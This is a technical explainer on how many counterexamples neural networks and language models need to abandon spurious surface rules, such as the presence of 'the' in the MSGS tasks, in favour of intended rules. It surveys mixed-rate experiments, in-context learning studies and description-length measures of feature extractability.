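# How many counterexamples it takes to switch a neural network from a surface rule to the intended rule

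## What is a counterexample to a surface rule, and how is its effect measured?

More than one rule fits any finite set of training examples. A neural network trained to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels may learn the shapes of the animals, or it may learn that cows stand on grass and camels on sand. The second rule gives the right answer on nearly every training picture but the wrong one for a cow on a beach. Classifying by shape is the intended rule, which is the rule the designer wants the network to learn and which fits all correctly labelled data. Classifying by background is a surface rule, a shallow pattern that fits most or all of the training data but is not what the designer wants.

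Both rules give the same training accuracy on examples where they agree, so a designer who wants the network to learn the intended rule has to supply examples where they disagree. To find out how many are needed, researchers have mixed a small, controlled share of such examples into the training data and recorded which rule the trained network then follows. Most of their experiments use short sentences, number sequences or simple images. The question also matters for AI alignment, where the counterpart of the surface rule is a proxy objective, a goal that earns nearly the same reward in training as the intended goal but diverges from it elsewhere.

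### One task and its four kinds of sentence

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a collection of sentence-classification tasks called MSGS. In one task, the network should output 1 if the main verb of a sentence is in the "-ing" form and 0 otherwise. In the training data, the word "the" appears in every sentence labeled 1 and in no sentence labeled 0. A network can therefore score 100% in training either by looking only for "the" or by finding the main verb and checking its ending.

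Crossing the two features gives four kinds of sentence, here with Warstadt and colleagues' own examples:

| | Contains "the" | Does not contain "the" |
|---|---|---|
| **Main verb in "-ing" form (label 1)** | Both features: ambiguous example. "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase." | Intended-only counterexample. "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase." |
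| **Main verb in another form (label 0)** | Surface-only counterexample. "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase." | Neither feature: ambiguous example. "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase." |

An ambiguous example is one on which both rules give the same answer. A counterexample is one on which the rules give different answers and the correct label follows the intended rule. The sentences labeled 0 also contain an "-ing" verb, "was destroying", in a subordinate clause, so searching for "-ing" anywhere in the sentence does not solve the task.

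Other papers use different names for the same four cells. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, call the surface feature "weak" and the intended one "strong". Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, define the cells formally. Let *s*(*x*) = 1 if example *x* has the surface feature and *t*(*x*) = 1 if it has the intended one. The surface-only examples in a training set *D* are those with *s*(*x*) = 1 and *t*(*x*) = 0, and their rate is their number divided by the size of *D*. Lovering and colleagues vary only the surface-only examples, whereas Warstadt and colleagues add both kinds of counterexample together, so a rate of 1% means something slightly different in each paper.

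The difference matters because a surface-only counterexample is evidence that "the" is not enough for a 1, while an intended-only counterexample is evidence that "the" is not needed for one. Intended-only counterexamples can also be harder to produce. Jha and colleagues point to the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where a common surface rule is to answer yes if the two share most of their words. Templates can produce any number of sentence pairs that share words without the second following from the first, but pairs in which it does follow and the words differ probably need a human writer.

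Training on one kind of counterexample helps only a little with the other kind. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the presence of the word "film" as the surface feature. When that word matched the label perfectly in training, the network classified 19.7% of the held-out conflicting reviews correctly. When counterexamples of one kind made up a quarter of the training set, it classified only 30.1% of the other kind correctly, which was absent from training.

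### The mixed-rate design

In a mixed-rate design, the experimenter trains otherwise identical networks on data sets that differ only in their counterexample rate, the share of training examples that are counterexamples. The experimenter starts with a fully ambiguous set of fixed size, in which half the examples have both features and half have neither, and replaces a chosen share of it with counterexamples. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of about 10,000 sentences. Lovering and colleagues replaced up to 50%, in sets of 200,000 number sequences and sets of 2,000 English sentences.

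Replacing training examples with counterexamples, instead of adding counterexamples, keeps the amount of training data constant. Jha and colleagues added up to 100,000 counterexamples of each kind to a base of 200,000 examples, so the size of the set and the balance of its labels changed with the number of counterexamples, and they had to correct for both statistically. But replacement can also change the label balance. Surface-only counterexamples all have the label 0, so at a rate of 50% only about a quarter of the labels are still 1, if the replaced examples came equally from both labels. Because the size is fixed, the number of counterexamples and their proportion rise together, so the design alone cannot separate their effects.

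The experimenter then trains several networks at each rate, because chance strongly affects which rule a network learns. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained 100 networks of each architecture on sentences that fit two rules for forming English questions, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. The networks within an architecture differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. In one architecture, the share of test questions that followed the structural rule ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across networks. Lovering and colleagues used three seeds per rate, which is few given how much results can vary between seeds.

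Researchers then give each trained network a conflict test, which contains only held-out examples on which the rules disagree. In a task with two labels, a network that follows the surface rule gets all of these wrong and scores 0%, whereas random guessing would score about 50%. Warstadt and colleagues use a correlation between answers and labels that runs from −1 (always the surface rule) to 1 (always the intended rule). A network can score 50% without following either rule. For example, if it outputs 1 for everything, it is right on all the intended-only counterexamples and wrong on all the surface-only ones, which comes to 50% if the test holds equal numbers of each. Jha and colleagues, like Lovering and colleagues, therefore report results for each of the four cells separately.

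Plotting the scores against the counterexample rate or number gives a dose-response curve. The curve shows the switching rate, which is the lowest tested rate at which the network follows the intended rule to a stated standard. The switching rate depends on that standard and on how far apart the tested rates are. If networks fail at 0.1% and pass at 1%, the real threshold could be anywhere between the two.

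A conflict test means little unless the network could have learned either rule. A network that cannot identify the main verb can only use "the", whatever the dose. Warstadt and colleagues therefore ran control tests, training the same networks on unambiguous data for one feature at a time. They excluded every result where the network's correlation on either feature's control was below 0.7. Networks pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four linguistic features. The researchers had already dropped some candidate features, such as whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, because only their most heavily pretrained network could learn them. Passing a control shows that a network can learn a feature, but the dose also depends on how easily the network can read that feature, which is called its extractability.

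The use of ambiguous training data comes from research on grammar learning, where Chomsky argued that children seldom hear the sentences that would show which rule is right but still learn the structural rule. The use of a small, measured number of counterexamples comes from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019), which introduced a method of training a finished network further on a few examples from a data set it fails, to see whether the failure goes away.

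### Fitting the counterexamples without the intended rule

Suppose 10 of 10,000 training sentences are counterexamples. The intended rule is right on all 10,000, while the surface rule is right on 9,990, or 99.9%.

The gap is about as small when measured in the quantity that training actually reduces. The usual loss for one example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. A network that always gives each label a probability of one half has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A network that looks only for "the", and puts a probability of 0.999 on the answer the surface rule gives, has an average loss of

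0.999 × (−ln 0.999) + 0.001 × (−ln 0.001) ≈ 0.0079.

The surface rule by itself thus removes almost 99% of the loss, and most of what is left sits on ten sentences.

A network also tends to learn the surface rule before the intended one. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) show that this happens when β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>, where β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> are the strengths of the surface and intended features, and α is the share of training examples on which the surface feature agrees with the label. With ten counterexamples in 10,000, α is 0.999 and 2α − 1 is 0.998, so the counterexamples lower the left side by 0.2%. In this early phase, the loss on a counterexample is higher than ln 2, the loss from guessing. The proof covers a simplified model of very wide networks, but Fazla and Hashemi saw the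 same order of learning in a standard image network trained on photographs of birds, where the surface feature was the background.

The network can reduce the remaining loss on the ten sentences by adopting the intended rule, but it can also do so by memorising them. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of memorisation in an artificial task. Each input contained an intended feature tied to the label and a surface feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The surface feature was scaled up so that the model would learn it faster. In one version, each input also contained its own random noise. Without the noise, the model learned the surface feature first and then moved to the intended one, because nothing else could explain the counterexamples. With the noise, the model used it to identify the individual counterexamples. Training loss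 fell to zero, so the model had nothing further to learn from the training data, and it failed on held-out counterexamples. The counterexample rate was 10%, a hundred times the rate in the sentence task above.

Larger networks have more room to memorise exceptions to a surface rule. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. The narrowest network got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest ones made no training errors but got more than 60% of the worst group wrong in testing, even though the training procedure gave the rare groups extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend towards solutions that require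 memorising fewer examples. If the intended feature is noisy and hard to read, following the surface rule and memorising a few exceptions can require less memorising than using the intended feature. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that is critical for this memorising, which may therefore be localised within the network.

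A network may also learn a third rule that fits the counterexamples but is not the intended one. Liu and colleagues saw this with a test set of sentence pairs meant to require arithmetic. After fine-tuning on 100 of these pairs, one network closed the whole gap between its scores on this set and on ordinary data. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples, and three simple rules were enough to score more than 80% on the set. For example, about a third of the pairs contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same label. The network's accuracy on ordinary data also fell, which is further evidence that it had learned something specific to the new set.

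The "-ing" task also allows a third rule, "output 1 if the first verb ends in '-ing'". This rule fits every training sentence in the table, including the counterexamples, because the main verb is always the first verb. Warstadt and colleagues guard against such rules by building the test sentences from different templates. For example, in "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children", the first verb is "built" and the main verb is "impressing". A network that uses the first-verb rule gets this sentence wrong, and one that has memorised its training counterexamples can't rely on them here. The researchers also tested ambiguous sentences from the new templates to check that a low score did not come from the unfamiliar wording alone. Different templates reveal only the third rules that fail on them, so a good conflict score is strong evidence against memorisation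 and somewhat weaker evidence for the intended rule.

### Counterexamples and unexplained exceptions

All ten counterexamples in the sentence task fit one available rule, the form of the main verb. Other research also counts examples that break a rule, but those examples fit no available rule. Readers can easily mistake these much larger counts for measures of the same thing.

Counterexamples to a surface rule all favour the same other answer, whereas random labels are spread over many. High accuracy despite random labels therefore doesn't show that a learned rule would survive as many counterexamples. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one, and accuracy stayed above 90%. The random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits,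 so among 101 labels the true digit appears about 11 times and each wrong digit about 10 times. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove more generally that, with enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the probability of a wrong label is below (*K* − 1)/*K* for *K* classes, which is 90% for ten digits. Below that limit, the correct label is still more common than any other.

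Irregular grammar is a second case. English forms plurals with "-s", apart from words such as "children", "sheep" and "fish". Under the Tolerance Principle, which the linguist Charles Yang proposed as a model of human learners, a rule that applies to *N* words stays in general use if it has at most *N*/ln *N* exceptions (*The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity*, 2021). For 10,000 words, that allows 1,085. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) tests the principle on language models. Yet on some of Warstadt and colleagues' tasks, ten counterexamples in 10,000 were enough for their most heavily pretrained network to adopt the intended rule. The two figures are compatible because a network that gives up a rule based on "the" can move to one with no exceptions, whereas a learner who gives up "-s" has no better rule for "children" and "sheep". The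 limit on unexplained exceptions therefore doesn't predict how many counterexamples it takes to make a network abandon a surface rule.

Memorising a counterexample also has different consequences from memorising a noisy label. Bayat and colleagues show that a model which has already learned the true pattern can memorise a few noisy labels and still do well on new data. Memorising a counterexample does harm, because the model can then fit it without learning the rule that explains it. Real training sets usually contain both. If 1% of the labels in a set of 10,000 are wrong, the ten counterexamples are mixed in with a hundred errors and differ from them only in that a single rule accounts for all ten.

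## How many counterexamples does a pretrained language model need?

A language model is first pretrained to predict missing words in a large body of text, then trained further, or fine-tuned, on a specific task, such as sorting sentences into two classes. It already has a good deal of information about language when it is given its first ambiguous example. Warstadt and colleagues built MSGS, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, to test whether more pretraining reduces the number of counterexamples a network needs, and found that it does. Networks pretrained on 10 million words typically needed between 30 and 100 counterexamples in 10,000 sentences, while a network pretrained on about 30 billion words sometimes needed 10 or none.

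### The MSGS experiment

The "-ing" task described above is one of 20 in MSGS. Each task pairs one of four linguistic features, which define the intended rule, with one of five surface features.

| Type | Feature | Question that decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Morphology | Does the sentence contain an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept"? |
| Linguistic | Syntactic category | Does it contain an adjective? |
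| Linguistic | Syntactic construction | Does it use the control construction, as in "Sue is eager to sleep"? |
| Linguistic | Syntactic position | Is the main verb in the "-ing" form? |
| Surface | Absolute position | Is the first word "the"? |
| Surface | Length | Is the sentence longer than a set number of words? |
| Surface | Lexical content | Does it contain "the"? |
| Surface | Relative position | Does "the" come before "a"? |
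| Surface | Orthography | Is it in title case, Like This? |

In a control construction such as "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. In "Sue is likely to sleep", "likely" describes the sleeping, not Sue. The two sentences have the same word order, so a network can tell them apart only if it has learned how words like "eager" differ from words like "likely".

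A program generated 50,000 sentences for each task by filling in templates. Warstadt and colleagues used separate templates for the test and, for some tasks, also split the words the task depends on between training and test. The irregular verbs in the test sentences, for example, never occur in the training sentences, so a network cannot pass by memorising a list of verbs.

All 13 networks were versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learns by filling in masked words. The researchers pretrained 12 of them from scratch on Wikipedia articles and self-published books, with three networks at each of four sizes of training text: 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public version, RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned every network on nine control tasks, one for each feature, and on the 20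 ambiguous tasks at counterexample rates of 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%. They did this at three learning rates, which set how much the network changes at each training step, for a total of 13 × 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 3,471 runs. Each ambiguous task therefore has nine runs per counterexample rate for each of the four smaller amounts of pretraining, and three for RoBERTa-base.

The correlation that Warstadt and colleagues use to score the conflict test is the Matthews correlation, and they call the result the linguistic bias score. Suppose the test holds 100 sentences and a network answers as follows:

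| Kind of test sentence | Network outputs 1 | Network outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended-only (correct label 1) | 40 | 10 |
| Surface-only (correct label 0) | 20 | 30 |

To get the score, multiply the two counts of correct answers, subtract the product of the two counts of wrong answers, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

(40 × 30 − 10 × 20) / √(50 × 50 × 60 × 40) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41.

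This network is right on 70 of the 100 sentences. A score near −1 (the surface rule) or 1 (the intended rule) is easy to interpret, but a score near 0 could come from guessing or from following each rule about half the time.

### The switching rate falls as pretraining grows

Pooled over the 20 tasks, the scores of networks with more pretraining move from mostly negative to mostly positive at a lower dose of counterexamples.

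| Pretraining text | Parameters in the network | Counterexample rate at which the scores switch | Counterexamples per 10,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 45 million | Switch incomplete at 1% | More than 100, if any number is enough |
| 10 million words | 125 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million words | 125 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion words | 125 million | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
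| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | 125 million | Partly switched at 0% | 0 for some tasks |

Warstadt and colleagues describe the switch as a phase transition, which suggests a sudden jump, but they tested only four numbers of counterexamples, too few to show one. The results would look the same whether the 1-billion-word networks improved steadily between 10 and 30 counterexamples or all switched at exactly 20.

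The surface feature also matters a great deal. When it was sentence length, most networks followed the intended rule without any counterexamples. They were most likely to follow the surface rule when the feature was title case, and somewhat less likely when it was the presence of "the" or the order of "the" and "a". RoBERTa-base was the only network that usually followed the intended rule on the tasks with "the" without counterexamples.

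One of the clearest differences between networks is on the task that pairs irregular past-tense verbs with title case. RoBERTa-base adopted the intended rule at 0.1%, or 10 counterexamples in 10,000 sentences. The 100-million-word and 1-billion-word networks did so reliably only at 1%, or 100 counterexamples, and the 1-million-word networks never did. The 1-billion-word networks were not reliable at 30 counterexamples, so the tested amounts show only that they need at least three times as many as RoBERTa-base. The true ratio could be much higher. The figure for RoBERTa-base also comes from only three runs of a single pretrained network.

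### Representing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues say that a network *represents* a feature if it passes the control task for that feature, and *prefers* the feature if it relies on it when another rule fits equally well. Their main conclusion is that networks learn to represent a feature long before they come to prefer it.

Networks pretrained on 1 million words do well on the controls for irregular verbs and the form of the main verb, and at 100 million words they do well on all four controls. Yet the 100-million-word networks mostly follow the surface rule when the training data are ambiguous, and they need more than 30 counterexamples in 10,000 to switch. Without counterexamples, networks begin to prefer linguistic features only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining, or 10 to 300 times as much text. Testing whether a network can detect the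 intended feature is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will use that feature.

The apparent change in preference could instead be partly a change in extractability, which is the explanation Lovering and colleagues favour. Once a network reaches the ceiling on a control task, the task can't measure further improvement, but the linguistic features might keep becoming easier for the network to read long after that point.

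The networks also differ in more than the amount of pretraining. The 1-million-word networks are much smaller than the others, because the researchers picked the network size that suited each amount of text. RoBERTa-base trained on news, web pages and stories as well as the two sources the other networks used. The pooled scores for the 1-million-word and 10-million-word networks also cover a different mix of tasks, because the researchers left out results where a network failed the control. The fairest comparison is between 100 million and 1 billion words, where the network size and text sources are the same and the networks generally passed the controls. The switching rate falls there too, from 0.3–1% to 0.1–0.3%.

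The task is probably easier than it would be with real data, because the sentences come from templates, their labels are never wrong, and every counterexample separates the two rules cleanly. Warstadt and colleagues point out that RoBERTa-base still adopts surface rules when fine-tuned on real data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. That judgement draws on grammar, meaning and world knowledge, and they expect a preference for such complex features to take more data than a preference for irregular verbs. Ten in 10,000 is therefore better read as a figure for a clean, simple case than as a typical one.

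### Later results with MSGS

All 13 networks in the original experiment shared one architecture. Researchers have since tested other architectures on MSGS, mostly through the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the number a child hears before adolescence. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first round, held in 2023. The organisers used six MSGS tasks and gave the networks only ambiguous training data, so the scores show where each dose-response curve starts but not how many counterexamples a network needs to switch to the intended rule.

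| Network | Pretraining text | Average linguistic bias score at a dose of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | About 2 trillion tokens | −0.24 |
| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion words | −0.37 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.10 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words, with other kinds of data allowed | 0.24 |

Llama 2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, was trained on far more text than any network in the original experiment, but its results varied widely. It scored 0.93 when the control construction was paired with "the", and −0.96 when the form of the main verb was paired with the order of "the" and "a". If more pretraining always strengthened the preference for linguistic features, both scores should have been well above zero.

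Two much smaller networks did better on average. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives a combination of the outputs of all earlier layers (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023, *Not all layers are equally as important*). Contextualizer was trained on text reordered to keep passages from the same source together. The design of a network and the order of its training data may therefore matter as much as the amount of text. But the large majority of entries followed the surface rules, as Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) note in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*.

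RoBERTa-base behaved differently in the two sets of results. In 2020 it usually followed the intended rule on tasks where the surface feature was "the". In the BabyLM results it almost always followed the surface rule on one of those tasks, the "-ing" task, where it scored −0.95. The BabyLM organisers used their own fine-tuning procedure and removed sentences containing words that were rare in their training text, and either change could have affected the score. A network's starting preference thus seems to depend on how researchers fine-tune it as well as on its pretraining, and its switching rate probably does too.

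Other results fit the original trend better. In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) pretrained networks with 9 million, 28 million and 98 million parameters on the same 400 million words of Wikipedia. The networks scored −0.55, −0.56 and −0.47, so a tenfold increase in size made little difference. BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters but was trained on more than 3 billion words, scored −0.10.

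Nobody appears to have tested the original doses on a newer model. The survey by Bazin and colleagues lists MSGS as a benchmark in the first BabyLM round but not in the second or third. The switching rates in the table above date from 2020 and describe networks with at most 125 million parameters. It is unknown how many counterexamples the language models in use at the end of 2026 need in fine-tuning.

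### Counterexamples in the prompt

Researchers have tested larger models mainly by putting the examples in the prompt. The model reads a few labelled examples and then labels a new one, and its parameters do not change. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 this way in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Each prompt contained 16 examples that all fitted both of two possible rules. One version, davinci, had only ordinary pretraining, while OpenAI had also trained the other, text-davinci-002, to follow instructions.

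One rule always followed the data set's standard label, such as whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. The other used another feature, such as the text's length or genre. Si and colleagues treated each rule in turn as the intended one and replaced half of the 16 examples with counterexamples that supported it. The table gives the share of conflict-test examples on which the model followed the intended rule.

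| Intended rule | Model | No counterexamples | 8 counterexamples in 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard label | davinci | 39.5% | 52.4% |
| Standard label | text-davinci-002 | 59.1% | 68.5% |
| Alternative feature | davinci | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Alternative feature | text-davinci-002 | 30.5% | 51.6% |

The counterexamples helped in every case, but neither model followed the intended rule reliably, even though counterexamples made up half of the prompt. The prompt's eight counterexamples are close to the 10 that RoBERTa-base needed on the title-case task, but they make up a proportion of the examples 500 times higher. The comparison is loose because RoBERTa-base updated its parameters over five passes through its training set. Si and colleagues also tested only one proportion of counterexamples, so their results do not show what proportion would make the models switch rules.

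Telling the model what the labels meant sometimes worked better than counterexamples. When the intended rule was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, eight counterexamples raised text-davinci-002's score from 28.7% to 66.0%. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with the names of the two genres raised it to 95.5% without any counterexamples. When the intended rule was whether two sentences shared their words, meaningful labels did not help, and counterexamples raised the score from 39.2% to 51.9%. Si and colleagues suggest that models may learn from prompts partly by recognising a task they already know, instead of working out the rule from the examples. If so, a hint about a familiar category would help more than evidence for an unusual rule.

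*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compares models with an ideal reasoner. Each sentence had two features, such as whether it mentioned an animal and whether it was set outdoors, and only one of them determined the label. If the features vary independently and evenly, each example after the first has a one-in-two chance of revealing which feature matters, so an ideal reasoner needs three examples on average. The researchers provided up to 20. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the human participants, but every model fell well short of the ideal. Fine-tuning a model on a small number of such prompts greatly improved its accuracy on unseen tasks, so models can learn to make better use of examples that settle an ambiguity.

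The number of examples also matters in tests with more recent models. *MatheMagic* (2025) gave models examples of arithmetic with altered rules, such as swapping addition and multiplication. Ordinary arithmetic serves as the surface rule here. The problem 2 + 2 is ambiguous because the answer is 4 under either rule, while 2 + 3 is a counterexample. The two rules gave the same answer to about 20% of the questions. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano improved steadily with more examples and levelled off at around 32. Two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, failed to learn the altered rules from prompts with up to 512 examples.

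Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, compared prompts containing only ambiguous examples with prompts containing only examples that identify the task. When the task was to name the sport associated with a country, Qwen3-235B was right 20% of the time with eight ambiguous examples and 60% of the time with eight identifying examples. However, each set contained only ten country-sport pairs, and the sets may have differed in other ways. A wrong answer also does not show that the model followed a particular competing rule.

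The same researchers then ran a more controlled experiment that does produce dose-response curves. They trained small networks to work out whether a prompt demonstrated addition, subtraction or multiplication. All results were taken modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counted. The correct rule was addition. The ambiguous example was (0, 0) → 0, which fits all three operations, and the counterexamples were number pairs for which the three operations give different answers.

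Each answer was correct with probability 0.95, and each of the 16 wrong answers had a probability of 0.05/16, or about 0.003. A correct answer to a counterexample is thus 304 times as likely under addition as under either other operation. After allowing for the occasional wrong answer, a counterexample adds on average

(0.95 − 0.05/16) × ln 304 ≈ 5.41

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of addition over either alternative, and an ambiguous example adds nothing. A single counterexample leaves an ideal reasoner with an average error of only 4%. The trained networks still had an error of 50% after one counterexample and 6% after eight. The next table shows their error for longer prompts and different shares of counterexamples. Guessing would give about 67%.

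| Average share of counterexamples | 4 examples in the prompt | 16 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 56% | 29% | 5% |
| 50% | 44% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 18% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

Adding ambiguous examples to the prompt raised the trained networks' error, even though such examples carry no evidence and should make no difference to an ideal reasoner. The error was 1.4% with 16 counterexamples alone, but 5% with an average of 16 counterexamples among 64 examples. One possible reason is that the networks had trained on number pairs drawn evenly from all those available, so a prompt in which most examples were (0, 0) was unlike anything in their training.

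## What decides how many are needed?

In Warstadt and colleagues' experiment, most networks ignored sentence length without seeing any counterexamples, but some needed 100 to stop following title case. Lovering and colleagues proposed that the number needed depends on how easily a network can extract the intended feature compared with the surface feature. A few counterexamples should be enough if the two are equally easy to extract, but if the intended feature is much harder, the network may keep the surface rule even when a large share of the training data contradicts it.

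### Measuring extractability in bits

A probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect a feature from a network's internal representation of each input, can reach high accuracy by memorising, so its accuracy is an imperfect measure of how extractable the feature is. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) gives an example using ELMo, an early pretrained language model. A probe on the model's lowest layer predicted each word's part of speech with 93.7% accuracy. When every word in the vocabulary instead had a random tag, so that the probe could only memorise which tag went with which word, accuracy was higher, at 96.3%.

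Voita and Titov therefore count the bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. They call one version of the method prequential, or online, coding. It works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a classifier, its starting weights and a training procedure.
2. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without using the classifier. With two possible labels, each one costs 1 bit.
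3. Both sides train the classifier on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gives probability *p* costs −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot.
4. Both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far, encode the next, larger block, and continue until no labels are left.

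The total is the description length. If *t<sub>i</sub>* is the number of labels sent by the end of block *i*, *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the classifier trained on them, *K* is the number of possible labels and *S* is the number of blocks, then

description length = *t*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *K* − Σ<sub>*i*=1</sub><sup>*S*−1</sup> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*θ<sub>i</sub>*</sub>(labels *t<sub>i</sub>* + 1 to *t*<sub>*i*+1</sub>).

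Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data. The table shows a made-up example with 800 labels and four blocks. For simplicity, each classifier assigns the same probability to every correct label in the next block.

| Labels to encode | Classifier trained on | Easy feature: probability of correct label | Easy feature: bits | Hard feature: probability of correct label | Hard feature: bits |
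|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101–200 | First 100 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 201–400 | First 200 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.6 | 147 |
| 401–800 | First 400 | 0.99 | 6 | 0.99 | 6 |
| **Total** | | | **124** | | **353** |

Both classifiers end up equally good, but the hard feature takes almost three times as many bits because its classifier needed more data to get there. In the ELMo example, the real tags took 173,000 bits and the random ones 302,000, so description length ranks the two tasks correctly, which accuracy did not. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

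Lovering and colleagues make this measurement by training the whole network instead of a small probe. They define relative extractability as MDL(surface)/MDL(intended), where MDL is minimum description length. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract. In the invented case, if the surface feature is easier to extract, the ratio is 124/353, or 0.35.

### Four features of number sequences

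Lovering and colleagues first tested the idea on an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence one item at a time, which they trained from scratch. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The surface feature was always the presence of the number 2, and they chose four intended features of different difficulty. They started with 200,000 ambiguous sequences and replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them with surface-only counterexamples.

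| Intended feature | MDL(surface), thousands of bits | MDL(intended), thousands of bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains the number 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| The first two numbers are the same | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two adjacent numbers are the same | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors with counterexamples as 0.1% of the sequences (200 of 200,000). When it was a match between the first and last numbers, the network failed to adopt it even when a large share of the sequences were counterexamples. The other two features fell in between. To spot a particular number, the network only has to learn one fact about that number, but to match the first and last numbers, it has to remember which of 50,000 possible numbers came first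 while it reads eight others.

None of the four features has a ratio between 0.002 and 1.26, which leaves a wide gap. The ratios also only rank the features by difficulty, so a ratio half as large does not mean a feature is twice as hard. They are hard to interpret as quantities partly because sending 200,000 two-way labels without a classifier would take 200,000 bits, yet two of the intended features took more. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to classifiers that overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident wrong predictions about the next ones.

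### Twenty pairs of features in English

In the second experiment, pretrained language models had to judge whether sentences generated from templates were grammatical. In one task, the intended feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the surface feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes it a surface-only counterexample, because "lawyer" is still singular but the verb no longer agrees with "teachers". Other tasks concerned words such as "ever", which need a negative or similar context, and sentences with a missing object, such as "I know what you recognized". Combining the intended features with surface features such as length, tense and particular words gave 20 pairs.

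For each pair, Lovering and colleagues started with 2,000 ambiguous sentences and used the same seven counterexample rates as before. They defined the switching rate as the lowest rate at which a model's F-score exceeded 0.99. The F-score combines the share of "grammatical" answers that are correct with the share of grammatical sentences that the model labels correctly. The test set contained 1,000 sentences with both features, 1,000 with neither and 1,000 with only the surface feature. A model that follows the surface rule scores 0.67 on this set. A model can score above 0.99 with up to 20 errors on the surface-only sentences if it gets everything else right. The set had no sentences with only the intended feature, so a model could also score above 0.99 by dropping the surface rule without fully learning the intended one.

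The researchers then ranked the 20 pairs once by relative extractability and once by switching rate, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a pair with a more extractable intended feature always had a lower switching rate. The table also gives the correlations for each feature's description length on its own.

| Model | MDL(surface)/MDL(intended) | MDL(intended) alone | MDL(surface) alone |
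|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

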